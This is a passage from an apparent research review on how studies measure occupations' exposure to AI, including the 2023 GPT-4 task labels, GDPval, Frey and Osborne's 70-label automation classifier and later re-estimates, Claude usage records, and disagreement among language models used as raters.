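| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

AI slowed the developers down, but both groups of outside experts had forecast a speedup, and they were wrong by almost 60 percentage points. The two groups' forecasts were nearly identical, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. The developers did not notice the slowdown even after doing the work, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

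A yes-or-no label could have hidden this error. The 2023 rubric requires a saving of at least 50 percent, so a rater who expected 39 percent would have answered no, as would one who knew the measured result. If the threshold had been 25 percent, the rater who expected 39 percent would have wrongly answered yes.

The trial included only 16 developers, and the uncertainty range for the extra time they took with AI was 2 to 39 percent. The setting was also hard for AI because the developers knew their code very well and had high standards for it. The result does not show that AI slowed down programmers in general, even in early 2025.

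It was soon out of date as well. In February 2026 METR published estimates from a follow-up that began in August 2025. Developers from the original trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, although both uncertainty ranges included no change. METR thought the real saving was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and the trial could not measure the time saved on those tasks.

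### Tests on professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests AI on 1,320 tasks that professionals from 44 occupations wrote based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared a model's output with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human expert in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

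The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave a very different impression at almost the same time. It uses 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, which took the original freelancers about 29 hours on average. Graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. Lund and colleagues note that, at publication, agents completed only 2.5 percent of the projects acceptably. That figure dates from October 2025 and is too old to describe the models of late 2026.

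The two results are compatible because the tests differ in difficulty. A *GDPval* task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and many take a professional several hours. The freelance projects are longer, often involve video or 3D models, and fail if one important part is missing. A rater asked in 2025 whether AI could "prepare architectural drawings" could have cited *GDPval* to support a yes or the freelance projects to support a no.

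Direct tests still depend on human judgment. Two human graders agreed on 71 percent of the *GDPval* comparisons. If wins were evenly split and ties were rare, they would agree about 50 percent of the time by chance, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.4. Graders for the *Remote Labor Index* agreed about 94 percent of the time, but two graders who each accepted a random 2.5 percent of projects would agree on 95 percent of all projects. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that graders would accept the same projects.

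Answer keys can be wrong too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got the right final answer on 49. The researchers had first marked several of those answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. If 5 percent of a key's answers are wrong, a perfect model will score 95 percent. This matters more as models improve, because errors in the key make up a larger share of the apparent failures.

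No published study appears to have compared results from such tests with the 2023 labels task by task. Neither *GDPval* nor the *Remote Labor Index* tests O\*NET's task statements one by one, so a researcher would first have to match their tasks to O\*NET's. The tests by Mertens and colleagues start from O\*NET tasks, but they cover only those where GPT-4 had predicted some time savings. They can therefore show how often a yes was wrong but not how often a no was wrong, because the researchers didn't test the tasks that GPT-4 had ruled out.

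The comparison would also have to use the right AI system. Testing a 2026 model shows whether a 2023 label is still true, but checking whether the rater was right at the time would require running a model from early 2023. For an E2 label, someone would also have to build the extra software the rater had imagined.

### How quickly a "no" goes out of date

A label can be correct when the rater gives it and wrong a few months later. ARC-AGI-3, a test of small interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, is an extreme example. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one.

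Time affects the two answers differently. AI rarely loses an ability, so a correct yes usually stays correct, while a correct no may not. Suppose that each year AI becomes able to do 15 percent of the tasks that it could not do before. After three years, the share of correct noes that are still correct is

0.85³ = 61%

The 15 percent is invented, and the true rate surely varies and is probably much lower for manual tasks than for tasks done at a computer. Old labels therefore understate AI's abilities most in the occupations where AI is improving fastest, which can change the ranking of occupations.

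Researchers nevertheless still use labels from 2023. Lund and colleagues trace them through studies published from 2024 to 2026 and estimate that the best models became 26 percent more capable over the same period. The percentage means little because it comes from an index with no natural zero, but the labels do lag behind what the models can do.

*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Yu, 2026) compares AI exposure with working conditions in 754 occupations. The data on working conditions come from O\*NET's August 2026 release, but one of the two exposure measures is GPT-4's labels from 2023. This is one of the safer uses of old labels because Yu compares occupations with one another and does not count how many workers AI could affect, but the results still describe exposure to the AI of 2023.

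Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* that researchers should reassess exposure scores periodically. This is sensible, but new labels alone do not show what has changed in AI. Average exposure across occupations is 0.245 in their newer index, which is fitted to Claude use, down from 0.345 with the 2023 labels, even though AI had become far more capable. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

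AI did not get worse at court reporting. The raters, the rubric and the information given to the raters all changed at once, as Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody can say how much of any difference comes from progress in AI. To isolate the effect of that progress, researchers could ask the same raters to apply the same rubric to an old system and a new one.

### What records of AI use can check

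Since testing every task is impractical, many researchers compare labels with records of what people use AI for. Mouchel and colleagues use Anthropic's measure of how far Claude has penetrated a task. The measure is zero for tasks with fewer than 100 recorded uses or a 2023 score below one half. For other tasks, it ranges from 0.5 to 1 and is higher when people hand the task over to Claude instead of working on it with Claude. The measure therefore cannot reveal mistakes among the tasks that scored below one half in 2023, which are about 44 percent of all tasks according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*.

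The cutoff at one half also makes the 2023 labels look better in general. Mouchel and colleagues used a statistic called AUC to measure how well the labels separate tasks with recorded use (positive penetration) from tasks without it. Leaving ties aside, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen task from the first group has a higher score than a randomly chosen task from the second. Uninformative labels get an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ones get 1.

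The 2023 labels got 0.766 on 3,391 tasks, which seems respectable. But 1,528 of those tasks had labels below one half, so the cutoff had already set their penetration to zero. Another 1,606 had labels of at least one half but no recorded use. Even if the labels could not distinguish at all among the tasks they called feasible, the AUC would be

(1,528 × 1 + 1,606 × 0.5) / 3,134 = 0.744

Nearly all of the apparent success therefore comes from the cutoff. Among the tasks labeled feasible in 2023, the AUC was 0.543, barely better than chance. Mouchel and colleagues' newer indexes reached 0.642 to 0.670 on the same tasks.

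The 2023 labels may still be right about what AI can do. Only 7.6 percent of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match had positive penetration, and AI can surely help with many of the others. A label of "no" can also be right for a task that people use AI for. Their fitted index gave its "no exposure" label to 304 of the 1,288 tasks with positive penetration in the data used to fit it. Most of these 304 tasks involve some writing, but their slowest part is something else, so people can use Claude for the writing without halving the time the whole task takes.

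The results also depend on who uses the platform. *Who Uses AI* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computing and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude but only 3.4 percent of American jobs. Food preparation accounts for 0.7 percent of conversations and 8.8 percent of jobs. A task that only kitchen workers do may fall short of 100 recorded uses because few of them use Claude, even if Claude could do the task.

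Yin and Ogut estimated how AI exposure relates to employment ten times, changing only the source of the usage data. The largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest, and data from Anthropic's consumer and business products gave results with opposite signs. If a hypothetical $10 billion retraining programme ranked occupations by platform use, 39 percent of the money would go to occupations that do not rank as exposed once the data are reweighted to match the workforce.

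There are still good reasons to use these records. They show what people do with AI rather than what raters imagine, they cover thousands of tasks, and companies can update them every few months. Repeated use is also fairly strong evidence that people find AI helpful for at least part of a task. Yin and Ogut accept that platform data are informative about active users, and Mouchel and colleagues call them an anchor, not ground truth.

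Researchers can also avoid the circularity. *Helping People Choose Careers* combines data on Claude and ChatGPT use and bases its limits on observed patterns of use instead of the 2023 labels. Anyone checking old labels should use the raw counts in a similar way and look first at tasks labelled "no" that people often bring to AI. Each of these tasks is either mislabelled or one where AI helps with a small part of the work, and a direct test could determine which.

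### Scores that mostly track cognitive work

A score can also fail by measuring something other than what its name suggests. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI*, compared three exposure scores with simple indexes of how much cognitive and manual ability 773 occupations require. One score uses GPT-4's labels from the study by Eloundou and colleagues. Another, the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), uses crowd workers' ratings of how closely AI applications relate to human abilities. Michael Webb's score measures how much the text of AI patents overlaps with task descriptions. The table shows the correlations.

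| | Cognitive ability | Manual ability | GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOE | 0.85 | −0.91 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 labels | 0.70 | −0.83 | – |
| Webb's patent score | 0.13 | not given | −0.03 |

The first two scores would agree closely even if both mainly separated office jobs from manual ones, so their correlation of 0.86 doesn't show that both are accurate. In Rai's analysis, both scores are associated with higher wages, but with lower wages after controlling for cognitive ability. A finding that "AI-exposed" jobs pay more may therefore only reflect higher pay for cognitive jobs.

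Rai fairly concludes that the scores substantially restate how cognitive a job is, but this does not make the labels wrong. Language models work with text and ideas, so an accurate score of what they can do should be higher for cognitive jobs. A correlation of 0.70 also leaves about half of the variation in the GPT-4 labels unexplained (1 − 0.70² = 0.51). That half surely includes some noise, but it could also include real information about AI. The patent score avoids the overlap with cognitive ability, but as Rai notes, nobody has shown that it measures exposure to AI either.

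The results on Claude use suggest a similar weakness. Among the tasks that the 2023 labels rated as feasible, the labels hardly predicted which ones people use Claude for. They are fairly good at separating physical from non-physical tasks, with an AUC of 0.815 in a test by Mouchel and colleagues that used no data from Anthropic. A ministry that wants to know whether AI affects tax preparers more than roofers can therefore probably trust the labels, but it could learn the same from an index of cognitive ability, without asking anyone about AI. There is much less evidence that the labels are right about finer distinctions, such as whether AI affects tax preparers more than paralegals.

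## Extending a few expert labels to every occupation

The 2023 labels covered every task, but most occupations in the best-known forecast of automation had no label. Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47 percent of US employment is at high risk rests on yes-or-no labels for 70 occupations. A statistical model supplied figures for the other 632, so a mistake in one label could affect occupations that no rater considered.

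### From 70 labels to 47 percent

The labels came from a workshop at Oxford University in early 2013. According to *The Future of Employment*, Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers read each occupation's O\*NET tasks and job description. They asked whether the tasks could be specified well enough, given big data, for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to perform them. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought machines could do all its tasks, if necessary after simplifying them. They labelled only the 70 occupations they felt most confident about, and gave 37 a 1 and 33 a 0.

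Osborne and Frey later described this step differently, writing that the experts had assessed "each task" of the 70 occupations. Both accounts could be true if the raters went through the tasks one by one and then combined their answers. But the 2013 paper includes only the labels for whole occupations and doesn't explain how the raters settled disagreements.

The missing task judgments matter because the all-tasks rule is strict. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) lists 17 tasks for accountants and auditors, an occupation labelled 1. If a rater was 95 percent sure of each task judgment and any errors were independent, the rater should have been only 42 percent sure that all 17 judgments were right (0.95¹⁷).

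The next step was to describe each occupation by nine O\*NET ratings, which stand for three "bottlenecks" that Frey and Osborne expected to hold back automation:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces
- **Creative intelligence:** originality and knowledge of fine arts
- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

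A Gaussian process classifier then turned the nine ratings, x, into a probability. It gives each occupation a hidden score f(x), and

P(label is 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

A score of 0 means 50 percent, 0.85 means 70 percent and 4.6 means 99 percent. Ordinary logistic regression would make f a weighted sum of the nine ratings. A Gaussian process has no fixed formula for f and instead assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores. Perkio, in *The Future of Work*, an Oxford student project that Osborne supervised, used a measure of similarity that amounts to

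k(x, x′) = γ² exp(−½ Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²)

Here ℓᵢ sets how far apart two occupations can be on rating i and still count as similar, and γ sets the overall scale. If γ is 1 and two occupations differ only on rating i, their similarity is 0.61 when they differ by ℓᵢ and 0.01 when they differ by three times ℓᵢ. A label therefore strongly affects the predictions for similar occupations and barely affects those for distant ones. For an occupation far from every labelled one, the probability returns to about 50 percent.

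The classifier produced probabilities for all 702 occupations, including the 70 with labels. It gave tax preparers 0.99, one of the highest figures, presumably partly because two similar occupations, accountants and tax examiners, were labelled 1.

Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability of 0.7 or above as high risk, and these accounted for 47 percent of employment. Another 19 percent was at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk. The 0.7 cutoff is arbitrary, and Coelli and Borland tested how much it matters. They also fitted two simpler models to the same 70 labels. Their employment data exclude the self-employed, so their figure at 0.7 is 48.2 percent instead of 47.

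| Cutoff | Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Linear model | Model with squares and interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.6 | 59.7% | 55.7% | 56.3% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |

Lowering the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.6 adds 11.5 percent of employees, because large occupations such as janitors (0.66) and stock clerks (0.64) fall just below 0.7.

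Most of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Frey and Osborne took this as a sign of two waves of automation with a plateau between them. Coelli and Borland think it is more likely a product of the model and the nearly even split between 1s and 0s in the expert labels. They are probably right, since the probabilities measure how confidently the model predicts a label and contain no information about when an occupation will be automated.

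### What the accuracy test measured

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier 100 times, each time fitting it to a random half of the labels and predicting the other half. Its average AUC was 0.894, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression scored 0.827.

They concluded that their judgments were "systematically and consistently related" to the O\*NET ratings. That is a fair conclusion, but it doesn't show that the judgments were correct, because the same raters supplied the labels used for both fitting and checking. If they had wrongly believed that machines could do every outdoor job, and outdoor work had been one of the nine ratings, the classifier could still have scored a perfect 1.

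The test also covered only the occupations that the raters found easiest to label. They were less sure about the other 632, so the classifier would probably have matched their opinions less well there. Frey and Osborne argue that the result is robust to the choice of the 70 occupations, since either half of the labels predicts the other. This shows that the result would hold with fewer labels, but other raters might have labeled the same occupations differently.

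For six of the 70 occupations, the published probability falls on the opposite side of one half from the label.

| Occupation | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Waiters and waitresses | 0 | 0.94 |
| Hunters and trappers | 0 | 0.77 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0 | 0.69 |
| Transportation, storage and distribution managers | 0 | 0.59 |
| Judicial law clerks | 1 | 0.41 |
| Surveyors | 1 | 0.38 |

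Frey and Osborne regard such differences as the classifier correcting labels that were probably mistaken. In their later article, they write that events proved the classifier right about waiters, because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. Eatsa is reasonable evidence that a restaurant can simplify the job enough to automate it. But they offer no such evidence for the other five, and one success doesn't show that the corrections are usually right.

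Some of the classifier's other answers are hard to defend. It gave hairdressers, labelled 0, a score of 0.11, but gave barbers, who had no label, 0.80. The raters would presumably have labelled barbers 0 as well.

### Do errors in the labels grow?

Each label stands for about ten occupations (702/70), so extending the labels multiplies the number of mistakes by about ten but does not increase their share. Suppose each label simply decided the result for ten occupations, and one label in ten were wrong. The seven wrong labels would make the results wrong for about 70 of the 702 occupations, or 10 percent, the same share as if raters had labelled all 702 at the same error rate.

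With fewer labels, though, the share that is wrong varies more by chance. If errors are independent, its standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9/70), or 3.6 percentage points, with 70 labels and 1.1 points with 702.

The classifier can do better than copying single labels because it combines the labels of similar occupations, which tends to reduce the effect of random errors. Suppose ten similar occupations are all automatable and each label has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the classifier scores the group by the share of the group's labels that are 1, the score falls below 0.7 only when at least four labels are wrong, which happens 1.3 percent of the time.

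They still distort the probabilities. If a share p of similar occupations is truly automatable and raters flip each label at random with probability r, the expected share labelled 1 is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = r + (1 − 2r)p

This pulls every probability towards 0.5. With r at 0.1, a true probability of 0.95 becomes 0.86, and one of 0.75 becomes 0.70. Any occupation with a true probability between 0.70 and 0.75 would wrongly drop out of the high-risk group, along with its workers.

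Based on Coelli and Borland's counts, if Frey and Osborne's probabilities were correct, random errors in 10 percent of the labels would lower the headline figure by about 2.3 points. Errors in 20 percent would lower it by roughly 6 to 9 points, because only occupations with probabilities above 0.83 would still reach the cutoff.

Frey and Osborne expected random errors and described their labels as noisy versions of an unknown truth. But they used the same formula for p, the probability that an occupation is truly automatable, and for the probability that a rater would label it 1. If random errors flip each label with probability r, the two are equal only if r is 0 or p is one half. Their method smooths the noise but doesn't correct the shift towards one half that these errors cause. Correcting it would require an estimate of r.

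Mistakes that follow a feature of the work do more damage than random ones. Imagine seven kinds of occupation, each containing 100 nearly identical occupations. Raters label ten of each kind and get seven of the 70 labels wrong. They might make one random mistake in each kind, or all seven mistakes might be in one kind of work that machines can't do, perhaps because the raters misunderstand what it involves.

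| | One mistake in each kind | Seven mistakes in one kind |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for automatable kinds | 0.9 | 1 |
| Probability for other kinds | 0.1 | 0, but 0.7 for the misjudged kind |
| Occupations on the wrong side of the cutoff | 0 | 100 |
| Labels that match the classifier's yes or no | 63 of 70 (90%) | 67 of 70 (96%) |

Both cases have the same number of wrong labels, but only the second puts occupations in the wrong group. The second also scores better on a test like Frey and Osborne's, because systematic mistakes are easier to predict than random ones.

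So the method amplifies systematic errors but mostly doesn't amplify random ones. High accuracy on held-out labels can't rule out systematic errors.

### The rule behind the labels

Coelli and Borland found signs of systematic error in the 70 labels. If dexterity is a bottleneck, jobs that need more of it should be harder to automate, but the occupations labelled 1 needed about as much dexterity as those labelled 0. The classifier's results show the opposite of what Frey and Osborne's theory implies. By their own figures, manual dexterity averages 22 in low-risk occupations and 36 in high-risk ones.

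This doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. Manual jobs could look more automatable because they tend to need less originality and negotiation. But the sample also gave the classifier few examples from which to learn that hands-on work can be difficult for machines. Coelli and Borland classify 11 of the 70 occupations as routine manual, and of those only plumbers got a 0. All nine routine office and sales occupations got a 1.

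Perkio refitted the classifier to the same labels using different combinations of 67 O\*NET ratings. Originality was the best single predictor, and originality with service orientation was the best combination. This shows which skills the raters thought would resist automation, though Perkio takes it as evidence of which skills actually do. The raters seem to have followed the rule that machines can do a job unless it requires original ideas or attention to other people.

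The classifier then applied something like that rule to every occupation. It gave writers 0.038, mathematicians 0.047 and roofers 0.90. The rule was plausible in 2013, but AI has since advanced faster in text, code and mathematics than in robotics. Low figures for writers and mathematicians may still be right, because the label required machines to do the whole job, but placing roofers so far above them is much harder to defend.

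The assumption about big data may have caused another systematic error. Coelli and Borland point out that collecting information is part of many jobs. The raters gave 13 managerial, professional or technical occupations a label of 1, and in 12 of them getting information is at least as important as in the average job. Accountants, for example, interview staff to check that a firm has recorded its transactions properly. If the raters ignored such work when they labelled accountants, the classifier would have extended the mistake to tax preparers, who must question their clients.

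### Other estimates from the same labels

Later studies produced much lower figures than 47 percent. In the best known, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that 9 percent of US workers were at high risk. As Coelli and Borland explain, the three researchers related Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the tasks that individual workers reported in the Survey of Adult Skills, which is also the source of the test questions in the OECD's expert studies. They then calculated a new probability for each worker, so two accountants who do different work can get different figures.

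A 2018 OECD study used similar data and found 14 percent across the member countries. In their reply to both studies, Osborne and Frey doubt that the work of truck drivers or cashiers varies enough to explain such a large difference, and they expect employers to standardise tasks when a useful machine arrives, as farms did for the tractor. They also object that Arntz and colleagues used workers' sex, education and income as predictors. Under that method, a female taxi driver with a doctorate counts as less likely to be replaced by self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades.

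The objection about personal characteristics seems sound, but it doesn't apply to the OECD study, which left those characteristics out. Coelli and Borland also doubt that differences between workers explain the 9 percent figure. They attribute the figure mainly to the survey data, which sort occupations into only 39 broad groups and so blur the differences between occupations within each group.

Osborne and Frey also argue that their classifier predicts held-out labels better than the OECD's linear model does. This is a good reason to prefer it for reproducing the raters' opinions. But as they point out, all three studies get their information about automation from the same 70 labels. The lower estimates are therefore not independent evidence about what machines can do, and if the labels are wrong, all three studies could be wrong.

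For *The future of employment revisited* (2023), Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge collected new labels by asking 35 Austrian experts from universities and companies about 99 common occupations in the winter of 2017–18. The experts judged whether algorithms or mobile robots would replace each occupation's characteristic tasks "to a significant degree" within ten years. This is a lower bar than full automation, but it also required the experts to predict the next ten years.

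The experts often disagreed. At least three quarters of them gave the same answer for only 45 of the 99 occupations. Sixty-three percent said yes for accountants and 57 percent for tax officials. Both occupations have a label of 1 in Frey and Osborne's data, which don't record uncertainty. Only 18 percent said yes for waiters, which is closer to the Oxford raters' 0 than to the classifier's 0.94.

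Lorenz and colleagues then extended the experts' answers to all Austrian workers with two models. The first used yes-or-no labels for the 45 occupations on which the experts largely agreed. The second used the share of experts who said yes, so it could also include the disputed occupations.

| Estimate | Source of the labels | Workers above 70 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, US | Oxford workshop | 47% |
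| Arntz and colleagues, US | Oxford workshop | 9% |
| Lorenz and colleagues, Austria: yes-or-no labels | Austrian experts | 45% |
| Lorenz and colleagues, Austria: share saying yes | Austrian experts | 12% |
| The same, with typical tasks for each occupation | Austrian experts | 20% |

The Austrian estimate fell from 45 to 12 percent without any change in the experts' opinions. Differences between workers in the same occupation account for a smaller part of the gap between studies. When Lorenz and colleagues assigned everyone in an occupation the same typical tasks, the estimate rose from 12 to 20 percent.

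They consider the lower figures more plausible, partly because the second model's predictions correlated better with data it had not seen (0.68, compared with slightly above 0.6). But those data were also the experts' opinions, in a different version for each model, so neither model shows which experts were right. "Above 70 percent" also means different things in the two models. In the first, it is the probability that an occupation belongs with the clear yeses. In the second, it is roughly the predicted share of experts who would say yes, so an occupation with 65 percent support doesn't count.

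### What happened to employment

As Frey and Osborne have insisted, their study did not predict job losses. *Oops* (2022), a look back at the study by the American think tank ITIF, nonetheless describes the 47 percent as a forecast of the jobs that technology would eliminate within 20 years. It concludes that after nine years these losses had not happened.

Coelli and Borland take this into account and test the more modest claim that the probabilities help to explain which occupations grew. Between 2013 and 2018, employment rose by about 7 percent in high-risk occupations and 11 percent in the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The full set of probabilities explained growth somewhat better. Occupations with a probability of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than those with a probability of 0 (p = 0.006), but the probabilities explained only about 2 percent of the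 variation in growth.

Even this relationship mostly disappeared once Coelli and Borland grouped occupations as routine or non-routine and as cognitive or manual, a distinction economists had used since 2003. Employment in routine office and sales work grew by about 1 percent, compared with 11 or 12 percent in the other three groups. The workshop therefore added little to the older categories as a way to predict where jobs would grow slowly.

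These results are weak evidence about the labels. They cover only five years, ending before language models spread. Rising demand can also offset the effect of automation on employment. Personal care aides had a probability of 0.74, yet their number rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million. An ageing population would need more aides even if machines could do part of the work. Falling employment wouldn't have proved the labels right either, since occupations also shrink for reasons unrelated to technology.

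### Keeping the raters' doubts

Some later designs keep more of the raters' uncertainty. Duckworth and colleagues extended the 1-to-4 grades from their expert survey to 2,067 work activities. They used a Gaussian process suited to ordered grades and published a variance for each prediction. For example, the activity "route mail to correct destinations" had a predicted grade of 3.82 with a variance of 0.64. The standard deviation is therefore 0.8, and a rough 95 percent range runs from about 2.2 to past the top of the scale, which is much more uncertainty than a reader would infer from the 3.82 alone.

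Their accuracy test is also less encouraging than Frey and Osborne's. The model came within half a point of the experts' combined grade 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent for simply giving every activity the average grade.

This may be partly because the model has little information about individual tasks. Duckworth and colleagues describe each task by the skills, knowledge and abilities of the whole occupation. Calculating a client's tax and interviewing the client would therefore have the same description if only tax preparers did these tasks.

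Smoothing also changed some correct labels. The experts had rated processing customers' payments and creating electronic backups 4, or completely automatable. The model lowered these ratings to 2.55 and 2.86, although Duckworth and colleagues note that both activities are already automated.

The design also does not remove systematic errors. Programming was among the three features that most reduced an activity's predicted score. Duckworth and colleagues remark that the experts who answered are "relatively safe, or misperceive themselves to be". Programming has since become one of language models' strongest skills, so misperception now looks like the better explanation, at least for the years that followed.

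Some information about uncertainty is also lost in two steps. The method for combining the experts' answers pushes grades closer to 1 and 4 than a simple average would. The scores for whole occupations are then averages of the predictions that don't include their variances.

*The Future of Skills* (Bakhshi, Downing and colleagues, 2017), on which Osborne also worked, chose occupations in almost the opposite way to the 2013 study. At workshops in Boston and London, experts judged whether demand for an occupation would grow, stay the same or shrink by 2030, and recorded how confident they were. The first ten occupations were chosen at random. An algorithm then chose two more sets of ten from the kinds of occupation it was least certain about, a method called active learning.

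This has experts label the occupations where their labels help the model most, whereas Frey and Osborne's raters labelled the occupations they found easiest. But experts may also make more mistakes on unusual occupations, which is a good reason to record their confidence.

The results were much less dramatic. About a tenth of workers were in occupations likely to grow as a share of the workforce and a fifth in occupations likely to shrink. For the other seven in ten, Bakhshi and colleagues say that "we simply cannot know for certain". They attribute some of this uncertainty to using 120 O\*NET features instead of nine. With more features, fewer occupations look alike, so a label for one occupation is less useful for predicting others. The study forecasts demand from many causes, including ageing and trade, so its figures can't replace the 47 percent. But predictions based on only 30 labels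 probably should be uncertain for most of the workforce.

The International Labour Organization's 2025 index started with far more human judgment. Polish workers scored thousands of tasks, and specialists reviewed some of the scores. A language model then extended the scores to tasks that people had not rated.

Scores between 0 and 1 retain more information than yes-or-no labels, but an average can still hide disagreement. An average of 0.5 could mean that every worker gave 0.5, or that half gave 0 and half gave 1. Only the spread of the ratings distinguishes these cases, so it should accompany the average when a model extends the scores to other occupations.

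The specialists' review is particularly useful for catching systematic errors, such as the workers' implausibly high score for welding. Left uncorrected, that score could have led the language model to score many similar manual tasks too high. Correcting it first is much easier than finding every affected score later. The language model can still add errors, because its scores for tasks that nobody has rated also depend on its built-in assumptions about what AI can do.

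## Language models as raters

Frey and Osborne's classifier had no information about automation beyond the 70 human labels in its training data. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about both AI and work, so it can label tasks without any human-labeled examples. Researchers use human labels mainly to choose the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives.

### What a tuned prompt carries over

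The procedure usually has four steps:

1. People label a sample of tasks using a rubric.
2. A model labels the same tasks from a prompt that contains the rubric.
3. The researchers see where the two sets of labels differ, reword the prompt and try again. They keep the version that agrees best with the human labels.
4. The model uses that prompt to label all the other tasks.

GPT-4 labelled the whole O\*NET list for the 2023 study in roughly this way. The human labels affected the result only through the wording of the prompt. If researchers try eight prompts, even thousands of human labels only determine which of the eight they use, and the rest of the judgment comes from the model.

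As with Frey and Osborne's classifier, a single labelling mistake therefore rarely matters, but one repeated across many labels does. Suppose the raters wrongly thought that AI could not interview people. The prompt that best fits their labels will probably lead the model to rate interviewing as something AI cannot do. The model will then repeat the mistake for tax preparers, journalists and social workers, even where no person labelled their tasks.

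Tuning can also make the model look better than it is. If all eight prompts would match people on 70 percent of tasks in the long run, the best could match on nearly 75 percent of a 200-task sample by luck alone. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the final agreement on human labels they did not use for tuning.

A prompt tuned for one model may also work less well with another. The 2023 researchers tuned their wording to GPT-4, and later researchers gave the same rubric to other models without retuning it.

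### One rubric, four models

Yin and colleagues had three newer models apply the 2023 rubric to the same tasks: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. They compared the labels with one another and with GPT-4's. Among the newer models, mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a 3.6-fold difference. Depending on the pair, two models gave the same label to between 57 and 73 percent of tasks, according to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*

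Scores for single occupations varied even more. GPT-4 had rated economists 10 percent exposed, but GPT-5 put them at just over 50 percent and Claude at 80, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*

Much of the disagreement could come from some models rating more strictly than others. Two scores for one task can differ by at most 1, so if two models' average scores differ by 0.37, their scores must differ on at least 37 percent of tasks, even if both models rank the tasks in the same order.

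But the models' rankings of occupations also "barely correlate", Yin says in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* Claude rated supervisory jobs, from chief executives to factory supervisors, as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them very low. The two models may have interpreted the question differently. For example, one may have based its ratings on managers' paperwork and the other on their responsibility for people.

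Progress in AI cannot explain why the three newer models' ratings differ, since all three came out in 2025. It may explain part of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which rated tasks about twice as exposed on average as GPT-4 did. A newer model could rate tasks based on the early-2023 system described in the rubric or on the more capable systems described in its training text. Yin and colleagues therefore warn against updating old scores by running the old rubric on a new model, because a change of rater would look like a change in AI.

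Some accounts of the study confuse mean exposure with the share of occupations that are highly exposed. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin describes the 14 to 51 percent as the share of occupations with high direct exposure, but the study's abstract describes the 3.6-fold difference as one in mean exposure. Northwestern University gives a wider range, 3 to 51 percent, for the share of occupations at high risk.

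### Nine models and British jobs

Henseke and colleagues tested more models on fewer items. They combined 44 general work activities, such as selling and writing long documents, with 25 broad occupation groups to get 1,100 task-occupation pairs. Five models from OpenAI, three from Google and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 rated every pair. Each gave a probability for every label from E0 to E3, using a time saving of 25 percent as the threshold. The researchers then weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each activity was in their jobs.

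The share of British jobs scoring above one half ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending only on the model. The models' rankings of the 1,100 pairs were much more similar, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92.

Both results are possible because a cutoff magnifies small differences in strictness. The models' average scores for jobs ranged from 0.29 to 0.46. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, close to that of one of the models. With an average of 0.30, 2 percent of jobs would score above one half. With an average of 0.46, 34 percent would, even if the models ranked the jobs in the same order.

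Some of the agreement on order came from activities that were easy to rank. All nine models ranked physical strength and physical stamina in the last two places among the 44 activities, and all ranked writing long documents high. Such large contrasts may partly explain why their rankings agreed more closely than those in the study by Yin and colleagues.

Henseke and colleagues also changed one feature of the rating process at a time. The table shows how consistently a single rating orders the 1,100 pairs, with 1 meaning perfect consistency.

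| What differs between ratings | Reliability of one rating |
|---|---|
| Random seed only (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.962 |
| Random seed only (GPT-4o) | 0.891 |
| Prompt wording (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.845 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Company | 0.756 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.745 |

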